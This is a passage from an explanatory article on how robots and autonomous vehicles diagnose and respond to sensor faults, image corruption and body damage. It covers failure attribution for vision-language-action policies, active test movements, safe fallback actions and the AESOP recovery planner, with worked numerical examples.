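Ziegler and colleagues selected 10 of the 22 main faults because of how their method had performed on them in preliminary tests. On the nine of these that they repaired, successful walking rose from 32% to 76% of runs. On the other eleven repaired faults, it rose from 47% to 60%. The smaller gain better indicates how the method would do on new faults, though these eleven faults were also simulated and occurred one at a time.

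The method also relies on the front-left foot's contact sensor, which marks the start of each stride. When that sensor was faulty, the robot walked in 71 of 96 runs with repair and 76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much would removing one defect help?

A camera image doesn't consist of a few inputs whose contributions can be added up. *Embodied Interpretability* describes a method that masks parts of an image to measure how much each region influences a VLA model's action. But a region can influence the action without making failure more likely.

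Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, measure the effect on failure directly. They define a defect's attribution as the fall in failure risk if that defect alone disappeared:

Δₖ = *r*(*c*, *s*) − *r*(*c* without *k*, *s*)

Here *r* is the probability that the robot fails, *c* is the set of defects present, *k* is one of them, and *s* is the underlying scene and instruction.

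Suppose a robot arm fails in 90% of runs when its images contain both fog and blur, 60% with fog alone and 30% with blur alone. Removing the blur would lower the failure rate from 90% to 60%, so the blur's attribution is 0.3. Removing the fog would lower it from 90% to 30%, so the fog's attribution is 0.6. If the robot can correct only one, it should correct the fog.

A robot at work can't replay the same moment with and without fog, so Sobolewski and colleagues trained a model to estimate the difference in failure risk from a single image. A pretrained network turns the image and instruction into a list of numbers. From these, one smaller network computes a representation of the scene, and another computes a representation of the defects. The defect representation has a separate block of four numbers for each known defect. A final network estimates the failure risk from both representations.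 To estimate how much the fog contributes to that risk, the software sets the fog block to zero, keeps everything else the same and computes the risk again. In the example, the estimate should fall from 0.9 to 0.3.

This works only if a block of zeros means that the defect is absent. During training, the researchers therefore penalised non-zero blocks for absent defects. They compared the risk after zeroing a block with the average risk in images that never had the defect. They also tried to train information about defects out of the scene representation, because the final network could otherwise detect the fog there and ignore the zeroed block. This succeeded only partly, as a separate test could still recognise defects from the scene representation with an AUROC of about 0.75, well above guessing.

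### Results on two robot policies

Sobolewski and colleagues tested the method on two VLA models, OpenVLA and π0.5, with 2,500 simulated runs of each. The possible defects were blur, fog, changed lighting, a changed table, a moved viewpoint and an extra object. They compared the method's estimates with those of three leading vision-language models, which were given a few examples and scored each defect's responsibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the average attribution error on a scale from 0 to 1.

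| Policy | Defects in the image | Trained risk model | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One | 0.095 | 0.207 to 0.246 |
| OpenVLA | Several | 0.101 | 0.237 to 0.308 |
| π0.5 | One | 0.019 | 0.332 to 0.405 |
| π0.5 | Several | 0.064 | 0.252 to 0.310 |

When there are several defects, the paper puts the trained model's advantage at roughly threefold, with individual ratios from 2.3 to 4.8. The comparison favours the trained model, which learned from about 1,500 labelled runs of the policy it was judging, and a responsibility score isn't quite the same as a fall in risk. The target values are also imprecise because they come from about 20 test runs per combination of defects. A measured failure rate of 50% therefore has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

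The gap is smaller if the robot only needs to choose which defect to fix. On π0.5, fixing the trained model's top choice reduced risk by an average of 0.5 percentage points less than fixing the best choice, while the shortfall for the best vision-language models was 2.6 points. On OpenVLA, the shortfalls were 1.1 and 9.8 points.

Fixing defects one at a time can miss the benefit of fixing two together. OpenVLA failed in 85% of runs with changed lighting alone and 96% with a moved viewpoint alone. When both were present, correcting only the lighting would reduce the estimated failure risk by just 0.04, and correcting only the viewpoint would reduce it by 0.19, because the remaining defect was usually enough to cause failure. Correcting both would reduce it by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85. If a robot's software evaluated only single corrections, it might wrongly rate both as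 having little value. Six defects form only 15 pairs, so the software could easily check them all.

In the hardware trial, a robot arm had to put a cube in a bowl. Sobolewski and colleagues physically dimmed the lights and added an extra object, but produced the fog and blur in software.

| Defect | Measured attribution | Trained risk model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
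| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The vision-language model overestimated the effect of the extra object, which is easy to see but hardly affected this policy. The trained model's match to the measured values is less impressive than it appears, because those values were based partly on the runs it had trained on, and the new images showed the same task under the same conditions. It mainly had to recognise the defect and reproduce its average effect.

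A high attribution for fog doesn't distinguish fog in the air from fog on the lens or a corrupted video signal. The list also mixes problems with the view and real changes in the world, such as the extra object. The method estimates what would be worth correcting but can't determine whether the camera is at fault.

### Repairing the image

Software can sometimes remove a defect from the image before the policy receives it. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network to do this for simulated robot arms. When black lines covered half of the image, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 2% of runs, and repairing the image raised this to 87%. But when the defect was random noise, which π0.5 already tolerated well, repairing the image lowered success from 87% to 79%.

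Repairing clean images can also hurt performance. The smaller policy, SmolVLA, fell from 58% to 47% on one set of tasks when the repair network processed every clean image. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching repair on only when software detects a defect, but the result would then depend on the detector.

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, had better results on a real robot arm. Their software chooses one of several repair networks for each image. Repair raised the number of successes from 3 to 35 in 40 trials with artificial motion blur, and from 0 to 33 in 40 trials in a darkened room with added noise. With clean images, the arm succeeded every time with or without repair.

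Repairing an image can also erase something real. In simulation, Fang and colleagues' software replaces everything except the robot and the objects it needs with a plain background. This removes distractions, but presumably also unexpected obstacles. On the real arm, the software kept the whole scene. *Run-time Observation Interventions* (2024) describes an earlier method that edits image regions that are irrelevant to the task but affect the policy. This improved success by 20 to 40%, but a region irrelevant to the task can still contain something the arm could hit.

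*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested image repair that switches on only when image quality is poor. When noise and black patches appeared mid-task, the repair raised the success rate by 7 percentage points, but the rate was still 19.3 points lower than in undisturbed runs. The software looks for nearly black rectangles and fills them in from the surrounding pixels. It could also fill in a real flat black box on the table, and the policy would then receive an image without the box.

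Even a perfect image may not help if the target moves while the arm is reaching for it. *ForkCast* (2026) therefore chooses at regular intervals between letting the policy continue and applying one of the available repairs. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* found that current general vision-language models are still limited in how reliably they can recover from faults, although accurate, human-level feedback substantially improved success.

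### Modelling the machine instead of its policy

A robot can also fail because its body has changed, even if its sensors and images are fine. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) used only external cameras to look for such changes in a human-operated robotic crane. One network estimates hidden properties of the crane, such as the strength of each motor, from about three seconds of movement. A second predicts how the crane should move next from the operator's commands and the crane's normal properties.

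One network's anomaly score measures how far the estimated properties are from normal, and the other's measures the prediction error. In 240 real runs, the property score was best at detecting moderately weakened motors, while the prediction error was better at detecting collisions. The score that rises is therefore a clue to the cause. The method also identified the weakened motor with 88% accuracy.

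Beddow and colleagues measured detection by average precision. A perfect detector scores 1, and random scoring gave 0.17 in this test. With the outside cameras, AWARE reached 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the best alternative. With precise motion-tracking equipment, AWARE reached 0.93 and the best alternative 0.90.

The researchers screened out perception failures such as blocked cameras, so these runs included no sensor faults. A blocked camera might well produce the same signal as a collision, since both make the crane's apparent movement differ from the prediction. Prediction errors were already a much less reliable sign of trouble with ordinary cameras than with precise equipment.

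The paper also acknowledges that a harmless change in operating conditions, such as a mobile robot moving on to different terrain, "may trigger false positives". Both scores compare the machine with reference runs recorded under fixed conditions. Updating the reference would reduce these false alarms, but if the software did so automatically, it could come to treat a slowly failing motor as normal.

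### What each method needs to know beforehand

| Method | Required beforehand | Case it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Structured surrogate | A list of sensors, and healthy readings for each part of the stride | A real, lasting change, such as a slope |
| Counterfactual removal | Runs labelled with each defect and with success or failure | A defect missing from the list |
| AWARE | A simulator of the machine, and normal runs under current conditions | A harmless change in conditions |

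The surrogate needs no examples of faults, but it lists only sensors, so it cannot attribute a failure to a change in the world. Sobolewski and colleagues' model has no block for an unlisted defect, but it can recognise many images with such defects as unfamiliar. When the researchers left out one defect at a time, a distance score separated images with that defect from known images with an average AUROC of 0.88.

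If the list is incomplete, the method could mistake a long ramp for a sensor fault. If the surrogate's healthy readings came from level ground, the constant tilt that the robot's gravity sensor correctly reported on the ramp would look abnormal. If the method then selected that sensor and treated the tilt as a fixed error, it would subtract 92% of the tilt within five seconds. Online repair lasts until the end of the run, so the robot would climb the rest of the ramp with a reading that showed almost level ground. ispace's lander made the same kind of mistake when it ignored a working rangefinder.

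## Can a robot find out by moving or looking again?

A dark shape in a camera image may be dirt on the lens or an object in the road. If the camera turns two degrees to the right, dirt stays in the same place in the image because it turns with the lens, while an object shifts to the left. A tyre 60 cm wide and 50 metres away takes up about 0.7 degrees of the view, so the turn would shift it by almost three times its own width.

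Driving straight ahead is a weaker test, because a tyre directly in the car's path mainly grows in the image and hardly shifts. At 100 km/h, the tyre would look about 29% wider after 0.4 seconds, but the car would be 11 metres closer to it by then.

The walking robot on the ramp could use the same idea. If it turned round, a real slope would tip it the other way, while a constant error in its gravity sensor would stay the same. Suppose the sensor reports a tilt of 12 degrees when the robot faces uphill and −8 degrees when it faces downhill. Half the sum, 2 degrees, is the sensor's error, and half the difference, 10 degrees, is the slope. Builders check a spirit level in much the same way, by reversing it.

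An action helps a robot identify the cause of a strange reading when the possible causes would produce different results. Choosing such actions is called active diagnosis, while passive diagnosis relies on readings from normal operation. Turning the camera can't distinguish mud on the lens from dead pixels, since both stay in the same place in the image, but spraying the lens can. A branch caught on the car is a real object, but it also stays in the same place in the image when the whole car turns.

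### How much does one test change the odds?

Suppose an object is four times as likely as dirt, so the odds of dirt are 1 to 4. The car can take another picture from the same position or turn the camera first. The probabilities below are invented, and they allow for tracking software that sometimes loses the shape.

| Action | Shape stays put if it is dirt | Shape stays put if it is an object | Odds of dirt if it stays put |
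|---|---|---|---|
| Take another picture | 80% | 80% | 1 to 4 |
| Turn the camera, then take a picture | 80% | 4% | 5 to 1 |

Without a turn, both causes would produce the same result, so a hundred more pictures wouldn't change the odds. If the shape stays put after a turn, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of dirt by 80/4 = 20. If it doesn't, the odds of dirt fall to about 1 to 19.

The software has to choose an action before it knows the result, so it needs an average over the possible results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence provides one:

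*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*r*) ln[*p*(*r*)/*q*(*r*)]

Here *p*(*r*) is the probability of result *r* under one cause and *q*(*r*) is its probability under another. Observing *r* multiplies the odds of the first cause against the second by *p*(*r*)/*q*(*r*), and *D* is the average logarithm of this factor when the first cause is the true one. *D* is zero if both causes give every result the same probability.

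Turning the camera gives a *D* of 0.8 ln 20 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.96) ≈ 2.08 if the shape is dirt, a factor of about 8. If the shape is an object, *D* is 1.39, a factor of 4. The two values differ because one possible result is stronger evidence than the other.

If a measurement's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, *D* equals *d*²/(2*σ*²), where *d* is the difference between the two predictions. An action that doubles this difference is therefore four times as informative.

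This suggests a test for the problem ispace's lander had, which was to tell a 3 km drop in the ground from a 3 km rangefinder error. Suppose the inertial estimate puts a lander at 5 km and the rangefinder reads 8 km. Tilting by an angle *θ* multiplies the beam's path to level ground by 1/cos *θ*. At 30 degrees, the reading would rise by 1,238 metres if the lander is 8 km up, but by 774 metres if it is 5 km up and the rangefinder adds a constant 3 km. With a typical error of 60 metres, *D* is about 30, which is enough to settle which explanation is right. A 10-degree tilt would separate the predictions by just 46 metres and change the odds by a factor of about 1.3 on average.

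But the larger tilt would point the engine's thrust sideways, and inside a crater the slanted beam might hit a wall instead of level ground.

### Tapping the brakes

Control engineers call a deliberate test input an auxiliary signal. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection* gives the example of a brake failure that a driver hasn't noticed but would discover by tapping the brakes lightly. It also points out that a linear system at rest produces no output without input, whether or not it has failed.

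Campbell and Nikoukhah, in *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection*, proposed auxiliary signals as an alternative to passive monitoring. A related paper, Nikoukhah and Campbell's *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection in Uncertain Sampled-Data Systems*, defines a "proper" signal as one for which the possible behaviours of the healthy and failed systems don't overlap, so the test is guaranteed to detect the failure.

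Suppose a car with the pedal fully pressed slows at 8 to 10 m/s² if its brakes are healthy and 3 to 5 m/s² if they are worn, and that a lighter press reduces these figures in proportion. The accelerometer may be wrong by up to 0.3 m/s² in either direction. At a fifth of full pressure, it reads at least 1.3 m/s² with healthy brakes and at most 1.3 m/s² with worn ones, so a reading of exactly 1.3 could come from either. Any firmer press is a proper signal because the two ranges no longer meet. Engineers would normally choose the gentlest press that works.

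The guarantee holds only if the errors stay within the assumed limits. *Planning for an Uncertain Future* (Ragan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on autonomous spacecraft, adds that signals designed for the worst case can be stronger than necessary. Recalculating them during operation makes them less conservative but may take too much computation.

### Robots that test their own bodies

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, applied the idea to a four-legged robot that wasn't programmed with its own shape. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. After one arbitrary movement, its software built 15 models of the body that might explain the sensor readings. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, carried it out and revised the models. After 16 rounds, it used the most accurate model to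 plan how to walk.

Random movements worked less well than chosen ones. Bongard and colleagues ran each version 30 times, with the same number of movements and about 250,000 simulations per run. The version that chose its movements was more likely to find the right arrangement of limbs. When the researchers removed the lower part of a leg, this version was also better at inferring that the leg had become shorter, and it could then plan a new gait. Earlier robots that recovered from damage by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

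But the candidate models differed only in how they described the robot's body. The software treated the tilt readings as evidence about the legs, so it might have mistaken a faulty tilt sensor for a damaged leg.

Ragan mentions later work on a robotic hand that identifies which of several models describes how it handles an object, and on robots that learn visual models of themselves. LORIA's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"* describes a six-legged robot that keeps walking after damage by using a large map of gaits, computed in advance, to find one that still works. It does not try to identify what broke.

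A robot can also look for a cause after it has drifted off its path, without making a test movement. In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (Ravie, Jong and colleagues, 2026), the robot sends a vision-language model its camera image and a short description of the drift. The model names objects that could have caused it, such as a fan. The best model tested scored 0.96 on a measure that reaches 1 when the model always ranks the right object first.

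But the model is told in the prompt that a disturbance in the environment caused the drift. The model may reply that the cause is unclear, but the prompt includes no instruction to consider a weak motor or a faulty position sensor. A second flight past the same spot could help identify the cause, since a fan would push a drone off course only near the fan, while a weak motor would affect it elsewhere too.

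### Testing a spacecraft's camera

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's three levels of causal reasoning: seeing, doing and imagining. Diagnosing a fault by observation alone is seeing, and making a test movement is doing. The counterfactual framework of Han and colleagues adds imagining, because its software predicts what each movement would reveal under hypothetical faults.

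Their simulated spacecraft circles an asteroid, finds known landmarks in each camera image and calculates its position and orientation from them. In the tests, the lens broke, harsh light and shadow hid landmarks, or a disturbance made the craft roll about the camera's axis.

The software calculates six numbers, which Han and colleagues call reliability tests:

- the number of landmarks detected
- the number of points that stay at the same place between images
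- the craft's own motion
- blur
- the movement of landmarks across the image
- the change in the craft's estimated position and orientation

Lens damage, like dirt on a car's camera, increases the number of points that stay put. Rapid motion reduces the number of landmarks detected and raises the motion measures. Poor light also reduces the number of landmarks detected, but the motion measures stay close to normal.

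For each possible cause and each candidate movement, the software simulates 30 variants and fits a probability distribution to the test results. After the movement, it updates the probability of each cause with Bayes' rule. Fixed thresholds are less suitable because the expected results depend on the view. The same fault produced different distributions in two views of the asteroid.

The software scores each movement *u* before making it:

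*S*(*u*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [*D*(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*₀) + Σⱼ *D*(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*ⱼ)] − *λP*(*u*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the current probability of cause *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the distribution of test results expected from this movement if *i* is the cause. The baseline *p*₀ is the distribution for a healthy system, averaged over the possible movements. The term with *p*₀ rewards movements that would reveal a fault, and the sum over the other causes *j* rewards those that would isolate it. The penalty *P* applies if the movement takes the craft too far from its planned path, and *λ* sets its weight.

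### Searching for a series of movements

A movement may be useful mainly because it makes the next one more informative, for example by bringing a well-lit region into view. Han and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of movements. The value of each movement includes the scores of those simulated after it, with later ones counting for less.

The search can't try everything, so at each step it picks the movement with the highest value of

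average score + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to that point in the tree, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the movement there, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried one movement 50 times, with an average of 3.0, and another twice, with an average of 2.8. The formula gives 3.3 for the first and 4.2 for the second, so the search tries the less familiar one next. When its time runs out, the craft makes the best opening movement found, and the search starts again with the new evidence.

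Every method Han and colleagues tested, including passive diagnosis and simple thresholds, found the cause of severe faults within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the planned movements led to the right diagnosis in all three cases. Passive diagnosis missed the mild rotation, and random movements were less informative than planned ones. The paper gives no success rates over repeated trials, so it isn't clear how reliable the advantage of planned movements is. The predictions also came from the same kind of simulation as the faults, which probably made them more accurate than they would be on a real spacecraft.

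### Separating every pair of causes

The score adds up the differences between causes, so the wrong test can score highest. Suppose the possible causes are A, B and C, and the table shows how well two tests separate each pair.

| Test | A from B | A from C | B from C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

Turning left has the higher sum but can never separate B from C. Kong and colleagues avoid this by using a geometric mean, which is based on the product and so falls to zero if the test leaves any pair tied. Han and colleagues' weights help only partly, because they reduce the influence of an unlikely cause *i* but not of the causes *j* it is compared with. A movement can therefore still score well for ruling out a cause that earlier evidence has already excluded.

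Kong and colleagues illustrate the need for active tests with a machine that has two control inputs, one of which may work at half strength. If the controller never uses that input, the healthy and faulty machines behave identically, so no amount of data can distinguish them. On their simulated Mars satellite, the failure rate of passive diagnosis stayed above 45%, while that of active diagnosis fell quickly as the method used longer stretches of data. Active diagnosis also reached its answers sooner.

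The test movements needn't disrupt a mission much. In one comparison of two runs by Kong and colleagues, the satellite's orientation followed a similar course with and without the movements, but only the active method identified the fault. Halving the available torque made diagnosis less reliable, as one would expect if smaller movements separate the predictions less. Errors of up to 10% in the assumed fault strengths, together with small unknown disturbances, had little effect.

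### Tests that cause a crash

A test movement can be dangerous. Ragan simulated a spacecraft that started at rest, 10 metres from an obstacle, with up to three dead components. These could include sensors and thrusters, so the software had to distinguish wrong readings from real changes in how the craft moved. When the software fired thrusters at random, or chose each test by looking only one step ahead, it identified the fault about as well as Ragan's own method did, but the craft stayed safe throughout in only 17% of trials. In most trials, the craft hit the obstacle or left the permitted area.

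Two conventional safety controllers assumed that the most likely fault was the true one and acted only to avoid danger. They ended with the right diagnosis in about 20% of trials.

Ragan's method, s-FEAST, uses a tree search that ranks any series of movements in which every step is safe above any that includes an unsafe step. A step counts as safe if the estimated probability of avoiding the obstacle and staying within bounds is at least 90%. In a four-step plan, each safe step scores between 0.8 and 1 point, depending on how certain the diagnosis would then be, and an unsafe step scores nothing. The plan therefore scores at least 3.2 points if every step is safe and at most 3 if any step is unsafe.

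In a harder test, the craft was already moving towards the obstacle at 1 m/s. In one version, both braking thrusters were dead. In the other, they had lost 80% of their power and both forward thrusters were stuck on at 10%. The software started by treating 40 possible faults as equally likely. The table shows how often the craft stayed safe over 1,000 trials.

| Method | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters weak, forward thrusters stuck on |
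|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Best test one step ahead | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Safety controller, one step ahead | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Safety controller, several steps ahead | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulations per step | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| s-FEAST, 200 simulations per step | 77.8% | 84.9% |

The safety controllers did badly because they acted only when a collision was close, and only then detected that the thrusters didn't work as assumed. In a similar run that Ragan describes, s-FEAST steered to the side of the obstacle, which was sensible under most of the possible faults, before identifying the dead thrusters. But even with 200 simulations per step, the craft failed to stay safe in 15 to 22% of trials.

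Ragan also tested the method on a laboratory robot that imitates a spacecraft. The robot had 0.78 seconds of computing time per step, enough for about 85 simulations, and it identified two dead thrusters and avoided a model comet. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* reports that the team also successfully adapted the method to a tracked ground vehicle.

### Missing causes and too little time

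Han and colleagues assume that only one fault is present at a time. If mud hides dead pixels, spraying the lens removes only part of the dark shape, which neither fault alone would explain. Designers can list each combination of faults as a separate cause, but a machine with 12 components has 298 combinations of one to three failures. In simulations, Ragan considered about 40 at a time.

Han and colleagues suggest that engineers create each fault on purpose so they can predict the test results it would produce, which is easier for a covered lens than for a rare software error. Ragan found that the laboratory robot needed a correction for leftover friction before diagnosis became reliable. A test chosen to separate the listed causes may not help reveal a cause that isn't on the list.

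Active diagnosis also takes time that a machine may not have. According to Han and colleagues, ispace's second lander landed hard in June 2025 after its rangefinder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. Ragan intends s-FEAST for faults that a spacecraft must diagnose within minutes. Ragan suggests a spacecraft with only seconds may have to switch to a complete backup system without finding out what failed.

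## What should it do while it cannot tell?

A car less than two seconds from a dark shape has to act before it can learn much about the shape. Suppose the shape is either a tyre in the lane or a patch of dead pixels in the camera, and the car can continue, brake hard, or slow down and look again. The losses below are invented, on a scale where hitting the tyre is a loss of 1,000.

| Action | Obstacle is real | Sensor fault |
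|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 30 |
| Slow down and look again | 60 | 5 |

Hard braking costs more when there is no tyre, because drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

### How sure does the car need to be?

If *p* is the probability that the obstacle is real, the average losses are:

- continue: 1000*p*
- brake hard: 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 20*p*
- slow down and look again: 60*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 55*p*

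Continuing is best when *p* is below 5/945, or about 0.5%, because 1000*p* is then less than 5 + 55*p*. Slowing down is best when *p* is between about 0.5% and a third, where 5 + 55*p* is less than 30 − 20*p*. Above a third, the car should brake hard.

A rough estimate of the probability that the shape is real can therefore be enough. The car should do the same thing at 1% as at 30%, and new evidence could multiply the odds by more than 90 without changing the best action. But the car should ignore the shape only if the software is about 99.5% sure that it is a fault.

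The middle option, slowing down, makes a large difference. If the car could only continue or brake, it should continue up to a probability of about 3%. At 2%, continuing would have an expected loss of 20, compared with about 6 for slowing down.

The thresholds also depend on the traffic. If a lorry is following so closely that braking hard adds 70 to the loss whether or not the tyre is real, slowing down is better even when the tyre is certainly there, with a loss of 60 compared with 80 for braking hard.

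*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot's decisions, not on the accuracy of one component. Dead pixels in the part of the image that shows the sky may not change any decision, so diagnosing them can wait until the car is in the workshop.

### When nobody knows the probability

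The software's estimate of *p* may be badly wrong on a kind of road its designers didn't anticipate. One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcomes are 1,000 for continuing, 60 for slowing down and 30 for braking, so the car would brake hard for every unexplained shape. If only one shape in 100 is real, the average loss under this rule is almost 30 per shape, compared with 10 for always continuing and about 6 for always slowing down.

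Designers can often defend a range of probabilities better than a single figure. Suppose they are confident only that between 0.1% and 20% of such shapes are real. At the worst point in that range, the average loss is 200 for continuing, 30 for braking and 16 for slowing down, so the cautious choice is now to slow down.

### What a second look is worth

The 60 in the table includes a later decision, because the car looks again after slowing down and then either brakes or drives on. Suppose the second look reveals a real tyre 95% of the time, braking then counts as a loss of 10, and missing the tyre still counts as a loss of 1,000. The average loss is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 60.

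If the second look caught 99% of tyres, the average loss would fall to about 20, and slowing down would be the best choice up to a probability of 71% instead of 33%. But the car gets closer to the tyre while it waits. If the tyre is so close that braking after the second look gives a loss of 200 instead of 10, the average loss rises to 240, and the car should brake at once if the probability is above 10%.

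Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The planner uses the current probabilities of the possible situations, called beliefs. For each action, it works out what the machine might observe next, how the beliefs would change and what the machine should then do. Computing an exact solution usually takes too long for a moving robot, so planners such as Ragan's s-FEAST sample some of the possible futures.

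A robot arm with more time can use a simpler rule and try the easiest response first. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a series of recovery steps, including pausing, retrying and moving slightly. The robot goes on to the next step only if the anomaly persists. A small movement can clear a false alarm that a pause can't, because it gives the detector a different image.

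### Stopping, and actions that are safe either way

For ground vehicles, the usual fallback is to stop. Stopping is simple, engineers can test it thoroughly, and it needs no diagnosis. It would have been the right choice for Cruise's taxi, which did further harm by pulling over.

But a stopped car in a live lane can cause a crash, a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall over, and a lander can hover only until its fuel runs out. Stopping can also depend on the sensor in doubt. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship whose vision-language model picks one of several numbered manoeuvres after a separate monitor raises an alert. If no manoeuvre is feasible, the ship holds its position and notifies a remote centre. At sea, holding position takes active steering and a reliable position estimate. If the satellite receiver caused the alert, this fallback could fail too,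 so the ship would need another fallback that works without the receiver.

Sometimes the machine has an action that is acceptable under both explanations. Suppose the lane beside the car is empty, and moving into it carries a loss of 15 if the tyre is real and 3 if it isn't. Changing lanes would then be the best choice for any probability between 0.3% and 84% that the tyre is real, so the car would hardly need to work out whether it is. The car must still be sure that the other lane is empty, preferably from a sensor that doesn't share the camera's fault. On the 737 MAX, not pushing the nose down when the two sensors disagreed would also have been acceptable under both explanations.

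### Reducing speed or capability

A machine can also keep working at a lower speed. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) tested this on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from a wing camera and steered it along the centreline. A second network screened for images that would lead the aircraft off the runway. Each image it flagged lowered the speed by 0.01 m/s, and normal control resumed as soon as an image was not flagged.

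To train the second network, the researchers simulated where the aircraft would end up from many starting positions and headings. They labelled each image by that outcome instead of by the size of the first network's error. The size of the error often didn't match the outcome, since some large errors were harmless and some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway.

On one runway, the share of starting states that led to failure fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, so most of the failures remained. One reason may be that the response was gentle. At the system's rate of 25 images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The detector also missed some dangerous images, including those of a runway with yellow lines. The steering network made errors there because no training runway had such lines.

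The aircraft can slow down without diagnosing the problem, but the rule for ending the slowdown can fail. If a camera froze on a safe-looking image, the aircraft would carry on at normal speed.

Besides slowing down, a machine can limit what it attempts. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes a drone that suddenly lost a camera. It stopped moving forward, turned about 180 degrees until a working camera faced the target, and then flew on. In tests with sudden camera loss, success rates were 74% for drones with two cameras, 85% with three and 92% with four. The drone only has to avoid flying in the direction it can't see, so it can continue toward the target instead of landing.

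### Distrusting a sensor for a while

If a machine has other sensors, it can stop relying on the doubtful one and continue. It should not reject the sensor permanently, which was the mistake ispace's lander made. It should keep the sensor running and use its later readings to judge whether to trust it again.

One good reading is too little evidence to readmit a sensor, because the fault may be intermittent. Suppose a loose joint spoils one reading in ten at random. The next 20 readings will still all be good 12% of the time, but the next 50 will all be good only 0.5% of the time. A healthy sensor whose readings each pass the filter's test 99.9% of the time will pass 50 in a row 95% of the time. At ten readings a second, waiting for 50 takes five seconds. Real intermittent faults tend to come in bursts, so the software may have to wait longer.

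The software on ispace's lander could have readmitted the rangefinder once its reason for rejecting it no longer held. It had rejected the rangefinder on the assumption that the inertial altitude estimate was right, which was plainly false when that estimate reached zero and the lander had not touched the ground. Readmitting the rangefinder then would have revealed the remaining 5 km, though the lander would also have needed enough fuel to descend them. The more obvious condition for readmission, agreement with the other sensors, would not have helped, because the gap between the rangefinder and the inertial estimate never closed.

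Software can also give a sensor less weight instead of excluding it. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a system that labels the objects in a three-dimensional scene from lidar and camera data. It relies less on the camera when the two sensors' features diverge. With failing sensors, its quality score fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a system that merged the data without this safeguard. But the rule always favours lidar when the features diverge, so if only the camera had detected a real obstacle, the system might give less weight to the correct evidence.

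### Keeping several ways out open

A large language model can assess situations that no designer anticipated, but it may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps several courses of action available to a robot until the answer arrives.

AESOP starts with a fast detector. It turns a text description of the scene into an embedding and finds the closest match among stored embeddings from normal operation. If that match is poor, the detector raises an alarm. The threshold is set so that about 5% of normal scenes also trigger an alarm. With a small language model, the detector runs about 20 times a second on a computer that a drone can carry.

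The alarm starts a slower language model, which assesses whether the scene is dangerous. The model can let the robot continue or send it to one of several recovery regions, such as a second landing site. For example, a drone should continue landing if it sees an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, but not if another drone is on the landing pad.

While the robot waits, a planner makes sure that these regions stay within reach. At every time step it computes a normal plan and a recovery plan for each available region. If *u* is the control input, *x* the state, and *i* and *j* any two recovery plans, the plans must satisfy

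*u*ⁱ(*t* + *k*) = *u*ʲ(*t* + *k*) for *k* = 0, …, *K*

*x*ⁱ(*t* + *T* + 1) is in recovery region *i*

Here *K* is the longest time the language model may take, and *T* is how far ahead the robot plans. The first condition makes all the recovery plans begin with the same movements. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared part of the plans, so it can still reach whichever region the language model picks. In practice, a drone slows down, because a fast drone would soon overshoot some of the regions.

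Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot reaches the chosen region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is accurate, that a workable plan exists at the start, and that an answer arrives within *K* steps.

AESOP was compared with two other planners in 500 simulated drone flights, with 1.5 seconds allowed for the answer. At its average speed of about 2.5 m/s, the drone would cover almost 4 metres in that time.

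| Planner | Reached the region the language model chose |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the danger is known | 15% |
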